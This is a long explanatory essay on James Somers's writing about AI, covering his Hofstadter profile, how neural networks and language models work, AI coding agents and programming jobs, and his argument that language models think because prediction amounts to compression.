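# James Somers's New Yorker case that large language models are thinking

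## Who is James Somers, and how did he come to write about thinking machines?

James Somers is a programmer and magazine writer who reports on science and computing, chiefly for The New Yorker and The Atlantic. Two of his New Yorker essays are about artificial intelligence. In 2023 he asked how much of the programmer's trade would survive AI, and in 2025 he argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are thinking. He had been interested in both subjects for years, and had once taken nearly the opposite position on the second.

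His first job was at a consultancy that built web applications, and since about 2018 he has worked at Jane Street, a trading firm that makes many of its own software tools. In *Writing, Technically* (2021), an episode of the firm's podcast, Somers, then the firm's writer-in-residence, told Minsky he estimated that he spent about 75% of his time writing code and the rest helping colleagues explain their programs. He described his job as being a perpetual outsider, "the dumbest person who can understand what I'm writing about". The description also fits his magazine work, which, according to Longform's list, covers avalanches, the immune system and the friendship that made Google huge. He taught himself to report. He says on his blog that he wrote his first two pieces from his own head and left the house to report the third.

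### The Hofstadter profile

In November 2013 The Atlantic ran Somers's profile of Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University. Hofstadter had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self could arise from matter that has no self. Its central analogy is with the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who found a way to write a statement about numbers that, read at a second level, is about itself. Hofstadter proposed that a brain, a physical object, similarly comes to contain a model of itself. He called this kind of self-reference a "strange loop".

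Hofstadter wanted computer programs to help explain how minds work. *Hofstadter's digital thoughts* (Mind Hacks, 2013) explains that a program can test an idea about the components of thought. Kim quotes one of his puzzles in *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview: "ABC is to ABD as XYZ is to what?" No letter comes after Z, so the solver has to decide what would count as the same change. Hofstadter was more interested in how a program reached its answer than in whether the answer was right.

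In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), Somers described a mainstream in AI that wanted machines to perform by any available means, "with little regard for psychological plausibility". Hofstadter's usual example of this approach was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In the excerpt in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks "so what?", since its victory did not explain how Kasparov sees a chessboard.

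Somers presented Hofstadter sympathetically, as a man the field had left behind but who might have been right. He wrote that AI changed and Hofstadter did not change with it, "and for that he all but disappeared". Somers also put Hofstadter's complaint to researchers who had taken a different approach. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, told him that Hofstadter had been tackling a really hard problem and that Norvig himself had wanted an easier one.

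Mind Hacks noticed at the time that the profile didn't say what Hofstadter thought of deep learning, the revival of neural networks then under way. Engineers had adopted deep learning because it performed well. But it was loosely based on the brain, and nobody could rule out in advance that people would learn something about thought from a machine built only to perform well.

### What a neural network does

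Somers supplied the missing explanation four years later, in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017). A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer holds many simple units, or artificial neurons, and each unit's state is a single number. Every connection between units in neighbouring layers has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on takes the value f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the w's are the weights, b is an adjustable constant and f is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero.

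Somers's example is a network that sorts pictures into "hot dog" and "not hot dog". A 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image has 10,000 brightness values, one for each unit in the network's bottom layer. These values pass up through several layers of a few thousand units each to a top layer of two units, one for each category.

At first the weights are random, and so are the network's verdicts. Training corrects the weights through backpropagation, a procedure that Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams set out in a 1986 paper. Suppose the picture shows a piano and the "hot dog" unit comes out high. Backpropagation measures the error at the top, works backward layer by layer to calculate how much each connection contributed to it, and then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After millions of labelled pictures, the network sorts well. Without any programmer specifying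 it, units in the lower layers have come to respond to edges, units higher up to corners and shapes, and some near the top to things like an open bun.

A large language model is a very large network of this general kind, trained on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, a task called next-token prediction. This needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the next token. If a passage reads "The capital of Italy is Rome" and the network gave "Rome" a probability of 0.2, the usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, about 1.61. At a probability of 0.8, the error would be about 0.22. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the weights slightly so that the error falls, and repeats this over an enormous quantity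 of writing.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. A user's question enters as a string of tokens, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one, often at random, weighted by those probabilities. The software adds that token to the string and runs the network again, repeating this until the network produces a marker for the end of the answer. Companies also train chatbots further, on sample conversations and on people's ratings of replies, so that they answer questions instead of merely continuing the text.

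This doesn't settle whether any part of the process is thought, but in 2017 Somers could already see why someone might believe it is. Networks trained on Wikipedia assign each word a list of numbers, which act as coordinates in a space of many dimensions where words with similar meanings are close together. If you take the coordinates for "Paris", subtract those for "France" and add those for "Italy", you get close to those for "Rome". Hinton thought that brains work in the same way and that a thought is just a big pattern of neural activity, or, in Somers's phrase, "a dance of vectors".

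Somers left Hinton's office unpersuaded. Neural nets, he wrote, "are just thoughtless fuzzy pattern recognizers". One program correctly captioned a pile of doughnuts but captioned a girl brushing her teeth as a boy with a baseball bat. He compared such systems with a friend's two-year-old daughter, who needs to see only one hot dog to learn what it is, while a network might need 40 million pictures. He thought the difference was that she would have what researchers call a world model, an internal representation of how the whole world works that she could use to make predictions. He suggested that AI might be near the end of a revolution, which was a bad guess, because three months earlier a team at Google had published the transformer, the network design on which today's large language models rest. But his test for real intelligence was reasonable, and it is worth remembering when he later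 argues the other side.

### How Hofstadter changed his mind

Hofstadter held much the same opinion that year. In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017) he complained that Google Translate had turned a German sentence about a maid bringing in the soup into "The maid entered the soup." He said the words meant nothing to the program, and he warned of the Eliza effect, the habit of assuming that any fluent language has thinking behind it. He also described getting stuck in a traffic jam on his way to give a lecture in Chicago. He could cross the muddy strip between the carriageways, speed later to make up the time, or ring ahead to say he would be late. Unlike a chess game, a situation in the world doesn't come with a frame around it.

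Somers never believed that machines were incapable of thought. He told Quartz that computing hardware could do anything a brain could do, but that existing systems imitated only the surface. He had always pictured machine intelligence rising slowly toward the human level and then leveling off. After the victories of Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, he had begun to wonder whether it would pass that level and keep rising.

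In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in The Economist in June 2022, Hofstadter described nonsense questions that he and his colleague David Bender had asked OpenAI's large language model GPT-3. Asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, it answered October 2016. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought it had absorbed a huge amount of text but had no concepts behind its prose, and that most users failed to notice because they asked easy questions.

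The examples are funny and show a real defect, but they are weaker as evidence that GPT-3 had no concepts at all. A network trained to continue text will tend to give a serious answer to a question asked seriously, whatever else it can do, and Hofstadter did not report trying a prompt that invited GPT-3 to object. He thought consciousness was even further off, because a system would have to know itself as well as a person does. He expected that to take decades, though he asked readers not to hold him to it.

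Hofstadter changed his mind about a year later. He gave his fullest explanation in the interview with Kim, posted at the end of June 2023, starting with a program he wrote in the mid-1960s. It made sentences by taking random paths through a diagram of English grammar and dropping in random words. Some of the results sounded meaningful but weren't. He asked himself why, and concluded that symbols have meaning when they track something in the world, coherently and over a long time. His old program's words didn't do this, but he now thought ChatGPT's did much of the time. It still made obvious mistakes, and he had recently seen it "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n = 1. He reasoned that if there is meaning, there are ideas, and that ideas imply thinking, which in turn implies some degree of consciousness.

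Hofstadter kept his test for meaning but changed his judgement of whether machines pass it. The later steps are much less secure than the first. He himself called them a slippery slope and said that nobody knew where on it we now stood. A reader can accept that a chatbot's words have meaning, or even that it thinks, without concluding that it is conscious, as Somers does in his 2025 essay.

The speed of progress and the design of the networks had also shaken Hofstadter. He had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, but within a few decades computers could play chess and Go, translate, and write passable poetry. He had also not believed that deep thinking could come out of a system without loops, and signals in these networks travel only from input to output. This is a little less puzzling because each token the network produces becomes input to its next pass, so a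 long answer does involve a loop of sorts, though perhaps a limited one compared with those in a brain.

The change was also less sudden than it looked. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post that circulated the interview, points out that he had been voicing such fears in private since at least 2014, while many people cited his public criticisms as authoritative. He has not become an enthusiast, either. In June 2025 he told the science writer John Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that humanity was like a driver who meets thickening fog and accelerates. The following month Gary Marcus, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, published a letter from Hofstadter to a reader who believed that a chatbot had woken up. Hofstadter replied that the chatbot's passages were glib banter with nothing in them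 that resembled "genuine reflection, genuine thinking". He was judging one genre of output, so the letter doesn't negate what he said in 2023, but it does make it harder to cite him as a plain convert.

### Programming, and the road to the essays

Somers's other long-running subject was programming, his own trade. In September 2017, the same month as his article on Hinton, The Atlantic published his *The Coming Software Apocalypse* (2017), on what happens when programs that nobody fully understands run cars, aircraft and emergency phone lines. Nancy Leveson, a software-safety expert at MIT, told him that serious failures come from the requirements rather than from coding errors, because the engineers had not understood the problem they were solving. *Hidden complexity in software could be a problem* (Braverman, 2017) highlighted the article's broader charge that programmers were struggling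 to keep up with their own creations while their tools had "changed remarkably little" since the 1980s. The people Somers interviewed wanted to move from lines of code toward models, diagrams and precise specifications that a computer could check or carry out.

Tim Bray, a developer at Amazon Web Services with almost four decades of experience, answered in November. He had first tweeted that it was weird to read non-coders on coding. He took that back when he learned that Somers was an accomplished developer, but added that Somers was still wrong. Bray wrote that very few programmers write life-and-death software, and that he had never met one who did. He had first read about replacing code with diagrams in a magazine around 1980. Writing requirements in some higher-level form for a computer to execute was another idea that had mostly failed. Meanwhile, he argued, programming had improved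 a great deal. Colleagues now reviewed each other's code before anyone used it, and some time after 2000 programmers had begun to unit test routinely, writing small programs to check that each piece of the software does what they expect.

Bray was right about the tools, and his scepticism about the end of code was justified. But his remedy doesn't solve Leveson's problem. A unit test compares a program with its author's expectations, so if the author has misunderstood what the aircraft needs, the test will still pass. A commenter under his post made the related point that the share of software able to do terrible harm was growing. When people now describe a task to a language model, they come close to the old dream of stating what you want and leaving the computer to produce the program. Neither Somers nor Bray raised that possibility in their 2017 argument.

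Somers wrote about AI and programming in The New Yorker in November 2023, in *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft*. The design studio Big Medium described the piece as his account of discovering how good AI is at writing code, and what that might mean for him and the industry. In November 2025, the magazine published *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*. In it, Somers, who had called neural nets thoughtless eight years earlier, argued that large language models do understand, in a limited sense.

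## What did Somers expect AI to do to programming, and what happened?

Somers got to know GPT-4, which OpenAI was selling to ChatGPT subscribers in 2023, by sitting next to his friend Ben, who had it. In the extract from his essay in Slashdot's *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft*, he admits he was afraid to use it himself. Ben was a much worse programmer than Somers. He had wired a speaker and a red light into a portrait of King Charles so that a message typed on a website would play a tune and flash in Morse code from the crown, but he couldn't get the device to fetch new messages. Somers mumbled some ideas and doubted it was possible. Ben then asked GPT-4, which suggested a feature of the storage service he was already using that made the job much simpler, and wrote the code.

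Another time, Ben had GPT-4 build the phone game Snake and then change it to show losing players how far they had strayed from the most efficient route. The change took about ten seconds, and Somers wasn't sure he could have made it at all. This unsettled him, because employers had always picked him for his ability to solve fiddly programming puzzles. In the blog post *a eulogy for coding in the age of gpts*, he thinks of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who retired, perhaps because AI had diminished the game. Somers had devoted much of his career to tedious tasks and obscure knowledge, and people could now get many of the same results without either.

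Somers became less worried, partly by thinking about chess, which is more popular than ever although machines surpassed human players decades ago. In the part that Longreads reprints, he grants that GPT-4 is impressive but argues that people without a programmer's training can't get as much out of it. He expected software to multiply as it got easier to make, leaving programmers to design, configure and maintain it. He even felt a little more secure, because he had never been especially good at the fiddly parts and thought his real strength was knowing what was worth building. He also changed his mind about what to teach his children about programming. Maybe, he thought, the thing to pass on "isn't a skill but a spirit". Many pioneers of neural networks had played with radios as children, and he imagined the next generation staying up late to tinker with the insides of AI systems.

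Somers predicted that writing code by hand would lose value, that there would be much more software, that programmers would stay in demand, and that people without programming training would get less out of AI than programmers would. Some of these predictions could be right even if others are wrong.

### The first responses

Three developers posted responses under the essay's own title. Simon Willison (2023), who writes a widely read blog about language models, called the essay nuanced and mostly agreed with it. He particularly liked Somers's remark that programming is less about knowledge than about patience, since programmers can endure "an endless parade of tedious obstacles". Willison hoped that AI would remove much of the frustration and bring many more people in. The programmer's advantage then looks fragile, because if the need for patience kept laypeople out, a tool that removes that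 need will let them in.

Josh Clark (2024), of the design studio Big Medium, quoted Somers on learning to use GPT-4. Somers had first asked for too much at once, and when that failed, he ended up breaking his problem into small, unambiguous pieces. Clark's studio was already using AI to write the visible parts of websites, translate code between frameworks and write automated tests. He thought people would now focus on what to build and why, and leave how to build it to machines, which still missed the big picture.

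Ben Werdmuller gave the most technical response. He felt that AI was replacing software libraries, the packages of ready-made functions that programmers share, more than it was replacing a program's main code. A function that ChatGPT wrote for a particular program would probably fit better than one from a library. But people maintain and improve libraries, and he wasn't sure that anything similar would happen to generated code, or that AI could keep improving if it learned from more and more of its own output. He asked whether the way people code would stagnate.

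### The end of writing code by hand

A programmer who used GPT-4 in 2023 typically copied its code into a file, ran it and told the model what broke. A coding agent reads the relevant files, writes a change, runs the program and its tests itself, and revises the code based on the error messages, often over many rounds before anyone looks at the result.

Martin Fowler, in *November Inflection* (2026), puts the turning point in November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, a model that worked especially well inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent. He quotes Adam Tornhill, a programmer of almost four decades, who wrote code by hand for the last time late that year without realising it. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* that by February 2026 Spotify's co-chief executive was telling investors that the company's best developers had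 not written a line of code since December. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, had written none for over two months.

A survey by Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, is more useful than the accounts from Cherny, who has a product to sell, and Spotify, which has shareholders to impress. Newport asked more than 300 developers how AI was changing their jobs, and in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* he reports that most had moved from writing code to instructing agents. His respondents were probably not a random sample, but Newport is not an AI enthusiast, and the speed of the change surprised him.

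The non-profit METR has tried to measure what the models can do on their own, using a method described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. On that curve, the model's chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t = h, and h is called the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon refers to the time a person needs, so a model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in a few minutes, or fail just as quickly.

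OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes in that paper. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

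Few employers would accept a programmer who fails half the time, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If β were 1, for example, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to less than 7 hours at 80%. Work inside a company is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google have published for their own internal work with estimates of METR's measure, extrapolated from the same models' general benchmark scores. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a manager can safely hand over a 27-hour job.

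Somers was still right that hand-coding would decline, though he didn't say when. In December 2023 Roland Tanglao, another blogger who linked to the essay, guessed that coding wouldn't go away within five years, "but what do i know". Coding hasn't gone away, but little more than two years later, many professionals no longer type code by hand.

### Can laypeople do it too?

The claim about laypeople fit poorly with Somers's own story. Ben was the weaker programmer, but he got more out of GPT-4 than Somers did because he had spent more time with it. Somers thought GPT-4 alone was a worse programmer than he was, but he called Ben plus GPT-4 "a dangerous thing". He used the chess term "centaurs" for such teams of a human and a machine.

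The machine half of the centaur has improved a lot since. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight active working hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had AI, so the pilot measured the gain from a better model, not the gain from AI itself. The result suggests that the choice of model can now greatly affect how much a person gets done.

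Meanwhile, people who can't program have started making software. One commenter under Newport's post, who had designed programs for developers to build but had never written code, now has "the timer app of my dreams", a sound controller and plans for dozens of games. The commenter acknowledges that no business depends on any of them.

When a business does depend on the code, even experienced programmers have got into trouble. In January a senior engineer told Newport that Claude Code had changed his job overnight and that a week's task now took him about two days. He later wrote that features he had generated with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had said he would fire him if it happened again. The code had looked reasonable but contained bugs that were hard to spot. Careful review might have caught them, but he said that code you didn't write is notoriously hard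 to understand, which makes the review easy to skip. He went back to writing most of his code by hand. Another commenter spent several days reviewing an agent's bug fix, and it passed a strict check by colleagues, but a week later the commenter could barely explain it to a manager.

So Somers's claim has already failed for small personal programs, but it still looks right for software that other people rely on. Programmers' advantage there now comes from knowing whether the code is good, and those who stop reading the code lose that advantage.

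### More software, but how many programmers?

Software has plainly become cheaper to produce, and presumably there is more of it. Whether programmers stay employed depends on whether demand for software grows as fast as their productivity. If agents let each programmer produce three times as much, employment holds steady only if people want three times as much software, and it falls if they want only twice as much. In 2023 a Slashdot reader expected developers to become ten times more productive. He thought most of them would still have work because there was so much useful software that nobody could yet afford to write.

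Layoffs are poor evidence either way. In *What do coders do after AI?*, Dash (2026) writes that the tech industry has laid off 700,000 people in the last few years, but he gives no source, and the total includes many people who never wrote code. He adds that plenty of companies use AI as a pretext for cuts their owners already wanted. The total also doesn't include how many people were hired.

Newport fears that beginners who hand everything to agents will never acquire the expertise to design complex systems. A junior engineer who commented on his post had found a job in what they called a cooling market, then noticed that they were reaching for AI too quickly and skipping the uncomfortable practice. If companies also hire fewer beginners because agents do the easy work, they will eventually run short of the experienced people Somers expected them to need.

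His list of the work that would remain has held up only in part. Agents now do much of the maintenance, and Spotify's engineers can ask for a bug fix from their phones on the way to work. His prediction about deciding what to make has been more accurate. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a part of METR's November update in which models had to design new tests of AI for METR's own researchers to judge. The researchers found none of them useful. This exercise was narrow, but it required something close to the talent Somers was counting on.

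### Grief

Somers had wanted to write a eulogy for coding, and in February 2026 the developer Nolan Lawson more or less wrote one, *We mourn our craft*. Lawson compares the programmer's new role to that of an airport security officer, checking that the AI hasn't put anything dangerous into the product. "The worst fact about these tools is that they work", he writes. He expected people with mortgages to give in and use them, and invited those who felt the loss to grieve with him.

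Many of the comments came from programmers who rejected the premise. One said that if language models coded better than he did, he would be approving their work without looking instead of checking it closely. Lawson agreed that Claude's code was often verbose and repetitive, but he had found that using more AI to review and clean it up helped. The comment that seems to have moved him most came from someone who had once made two small contributions to Pinafore, an open-source program that Lawson maintained. Lawson had reviewed the code, fixed it and made sure its writer got credit. The commenter wrote that perhaps AI could now produce a Pinafore, but then the two of them would never have met.

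Dash divides coders into a larger group who took up coding as a steady, well-paid job and a smaller group who would code on nights and weekends anyway. He thinks employers will treat the first group ruthlessly, while many in the second will keep their jobs but lose what they loved about them. He also told The New York Times Magazine that in coding, unlike in the arts, AI takes away the drudgery and leaves people the soulful parts. That claim fits badly with his own account of people who took a quiet pride in elegant code. It doesn't fit Somers's experience at all, because he found the fiddly parts the most calming.

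Chess offers some comfort, though less than Somers took from it. A 23-year-old who programs for fun commented on Lawson's essay that no robot would replace that, which is probably true. But people play chess for its own sake, and hardly anyone has ever earned a salary just for finding good moves.

### Will other work go the same way?

In 2023 Somers suspected that programmers had seen the future before other people, and that sceptical non-programmers who had seen ChatGPT produce wooden prose and bogus facts were "still underestimating what's happening". Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, made a much stronger version of the argument in a viral essay in February 2026. He argued that AI could disrupt jobs more severely than the pandemic had. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, called the essay "weaponized hype" and pointed out that Shumer had no data to show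 that AI could write complex apps without errors.

Newport objects that programming is a special case. He says that almost every AI breakthrough over the preceding year was in code or mathematics, which have highly structured languages and enormous amounts of specialised training data. He argues that if the industry still struggles to use the tools sensibly even there, people should stop expecting a machine that solves everything and treat AI as a normal technology.

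Another reason to think coding is special is that a computer can check much of it. An agent can run its program and see whether it works, and the agent's developers can use the result in training. No such test exists for a legal strategy or a eulogy. "I feel like programmers have it easy", Willison told Clive Thompson, who interviewed more than 70 developers for The New York Times Magazine. Willison reproduces the passage in *Coding After Coders*. Results outside coding give Newport some support. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from her workplace, the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

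Newport explains persuasively why AI changed coding first, but he is less persuasive that other work won't follow. A model can be worse than a good employee and still change the employee's job, as the models of early 2025 did in programming before most developers stopped typing code themselves. His description of the industry as a mess also relies heavily on one engineer and on people who wrote to him, while several of his commenters were shipping working products and enjoying themselves.

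Somers (2026), in *The paper computer*, an April post on his blog, asks whether AI, now that it is "actually good", could let him use a computer less. He would like to answer the day's emails with a pen, by ticking a box on a printed invitation or marking up a draft on the couch, and have software send the replies as if he had typed them. He likes to arrange a complicated outline with note cards on a table, because he can stack, cut or draw on them without anyone having programmed those options. He can't work this way now because paper doesn't sync. A big wall calendar may be the best way to plan a project, but it can't add a meeting when an invitation arrives.

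A roboticist Somers had interviewed hoped that machines able to scan and place boulders would bring back dry stone walls, which people stopped building because they take too much labour. Somers wanted something similar for computing, a future that was "less futuristic than pastoral". He wrote his first draft by hand in a small notebook and uploaded it to ChatGPT, which transcribed it almost perfectly. He wasn't sure that the rest of this future would happen, or that other people would want it.

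## What does Somers mean by thinking, and how does his argument run?

*The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* starts from a definition. As Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, summarises it, thinking means using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what you expect to happen. Somers took this partly from a book by the computer scientist Eric Baum. He then talked to experts on how large language models operate, and noted that next-token prediction resembles what Baum described. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

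1. Understanding, or having a grasp of what is going on, is a kind of thinking.
2. To understand something is to have a compressed model of it and to use that model to predict.
3. Large language models build such models and use them.
4. So large language models think, in that sense.

The second premise must be that having a compressed model is enough for understanding. If such a model were only one ingredient, a chatbot could have it and still understand nothing.

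Somers illustrates the idea with a story about his friend Max, which Med Kharbach retells in *Does AI Think and Understand?*. On a scorching day, Max was at a playground where the children's sprinkler didn't work. He photographed a maze of old pipes and valves and asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for help. It identified a backflow preventer, a device used in irrigation systems, and pointed out a yellow valve that probably controlled the water. Max turned the valve, and the children cheered.

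ChatGPT's training data presumably contained no description of these particular pipes. To give a useful answer, it had to identify the type of equipment from a photograph and predict what would happen if Max turned one of the valves. But this is a single story, and people are more likely to repeat stories in which the chatbot was right. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, quotes Somers's question about how convincing an illusion of understanding must be before people stop calling it an illusion. However convincing it is, an illusion can still be an illusion. Whether ChatGPT understood the plumbing depends on how it arrived at the yellow valve, so Somers needs a theory of understanding as well as an anecdote.

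### Understanding, reasoning and inner life

Somers considers understanding "an underappreciated kind of thinking". A driver who sees a ball roll into the road and brakes has understood that a child may follow, perhaps before any words come to mind. Somers thinks people have confused themselves about AI by picturing thought as something conscious, "like a Joycean inner monologue", and he doesn't believe that ChatGPT has an inner life.

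Anyone who insists that thinking requires awareness will reject the first premise. Somers would then have to give up the word "thinking", but he could still claim that the machine understands. The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *A Comment on Noah Smith's "The Moderately Easy Problem of Consciousness"*, describes GPT-3.5 as a particularly fancy compression algorithm and feels no moral pressure to ask what it is like to be one. Somers could accept this view, although it sounds like a rebuttal.

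Reasoning, which Kharbach defines as working through a problem step by step, is different again. He thinks AI does it without being conscious. A pupil can follow the steps of long division without knowing why they work, and the driver understands without going through any steps. The steps a chatbot writes out are also doubtful evidence of how it reached an answer. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, warns that its explanations may be rationalisations after the fact. He adds that people's explanations may be too, citing split-brain patients who invent reasons for their odd behaviour.

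### Baum's thesis

Baum worked on neural networks and later on programs that evolve. In the abstract of a 2004 NASA talk, *What is Thought?*, he defined meaning as "the computational exploitation of the compact underlying structure of the world". His book of the same title appeared that year. According to Laakso's review, also titled *What Is Thought?*, Baum held that thought is the running of a program encoded in DNA, and that understanding results from the program's compactness.

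A list of the first 1,000 square numbers shows why compactness might matter. The list takes 5,543 digits to write out. The rule "square every whole number from 1 to 1,000" takes fewer than 50 characters and loses nothing. Someone with the rule can also work out the next square, 1,002,001, which the list alone doesn't provide.

Baum supports the thesis with a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Suppose a 100-bit program reproduces a million bits of observations. There are fewer than 2^101 programs that short but 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit records, so a record with no pattern is extremely unlikely to match any of them. The program has almost certainly captured something about whatever produced the observations, and it will probably predict later ones too.

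Baum had evolution in mind, which compressed the experience of countless ancestors into a genome. Somers extends the idea to AI models, which "compress experience just like real neural networks do", in a line Kharbach quotes. Somers also cites the neuroscientists Doris Tsao and Jonathan Cohen, as well as Hofstadter, who had by then changed his mind about these systems. "You could say they are thinking, just in a somewhat alien way," Hofstadter told him.

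### Why prediction is compression

Training a language model to predict text is mathematically the same task as training it to compress text. To see why, we can picture every possible message laid out in alphabetical order along a line from 0 to 1, each occupying a stretch as long as its probability. A sender can identify a message by sending a binary number that falls inside its stretch. Each binary digit, or bit, halves the part of the line where the number could lie, so it takes about −log₂ p bits to pin down a stretch of length p. A message with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1000 takes about 10, because ten halvings divide the line into 1,024 parts.

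This method, arithmetic coding, works one symbol at a time. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of encoding "AIXI". The predictor assigns the first letter, A, a probability of 0.45, so the sender keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45 on the number line. It then assigns I a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to a length of 0.27. The code for all four letters is seven bits long. The receiver runs the same predictor, gets the same probabilities and uses them to decode the letters.

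With a language model as the predictor, a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, and rounding adds at most two bits to the whole text, whatever its length. If the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.2, the token takes 2.32 bits, and at 0.8 it takes 0.32. These are the training errors of 1.61 and 0.22 from the earlier example, converted from natural logarithms to base 2. Every adjustment that reduces the training error also shortens the compressed file the model could produce, even if nobody uses it for compression.

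### How well language models compress

Delétang and colleagues tested this on three collections of data, each a gigabyte in size: Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. They cut the data into chunks of 2,048 bytes and compressed each with Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model trained on text. They compared it with two general-purpose compressors, gzip and LZMA2, and with PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound. These are the compressed sizes as a share of the original:

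| Data | gzip | LZMA2 | PNG or FLAC | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 32.3% | 23.0% | – | 8.3% |
| Photographs | 70.7% | 57.9% | 58.5% | 48.0% |
| Speech | 36.4% | 29.9% | 30.9% | 21.0% |

The paper's abstract gives even better figures for Chinchilla, which compressed photographs to 43.4% of their original size and speech to 16.4%. Chinchilla saved no space on random data, which has no patterns to exploit.

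Surprisingly, Chinchilla could compress pictures and sound even though it was trained on text. Small networks that the team trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the photographs. Chinchilla seems to have picked up the patterns in each chunk as it processed it, without any change to its weights. But that is weak evidence of understanding in any richer sense, because a model can compress a picture by using the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be equally bright, without recognising that the picture shows a dog.

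The receiver also needs a copy of the model. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, so if the model counts as part of the compressed file, the result is about 140 times the size of the original. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla's total would be smaller than LZMA2's only after about 950 gigabytes of similar text. The model's size matters for Baum's argument, which requires a program much smaller than the data it fits. Chinchilla meets that requirement because its training text ran to 1.4 trillion tokens, or several terabytes.

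Later work has improved on these numbers. In *Understanding is Compression*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) used models suited to each kind of data and shrank photographs to about a fifth of their size and speech to about a sixth, again not counting the size of the models. They concluded that better understanding leads to better compression, but they measured only compression and assumed that a model trained on images understands images better. *Know Your Limits* (2025) describes large language models as by far the most effective compressors of language today. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that models that compress text better also tend to score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. We would expect this if Somers's theory were right, but a correlation with test scores can't show that understanding is the same thing as compression.

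### Compression without understanding

A zip program can compress a novel without understanding the plot, which is a problem for the second premise. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) offers a better example. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler compressed the records into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed them by rewriting the catalogue in shorthand, but that wouldn't help anyone predict where Venus will be next month, as Kepler's laws do.

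Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is the "shadow" of understanding. They think understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts are related, and such a model makes compression possible because nobody needs to store what they can predict. The stenographer also found patterns, but only in the notation. The question for a language model is therefore whether it has captured patterns in the world that the text describes or only patterns in the text. They add that even patterns in the text can be deep, since a system that has learned English grammar has captured far more than one that has counted which words occur together.

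A mathematical result that Mazor, Morgan and Pass published in October 2026 points the same way. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* proves that a good next-token predictor always yields a good compressor, but that the reverse holds only for compressors that keep messages in alphabetical order. Other compressors can be perfect and still be useless for prediction, provided that one-way functions exist. One-way functions are calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to undo, and most cryptographers believe they exist. Suppose a file begins with a long stretch of scrambled digits and ends with the short key that generated them. A compressor that sees the whole file can store only the key. A predictor reading from left to right reaches the digits before the key and can't guess any of them.

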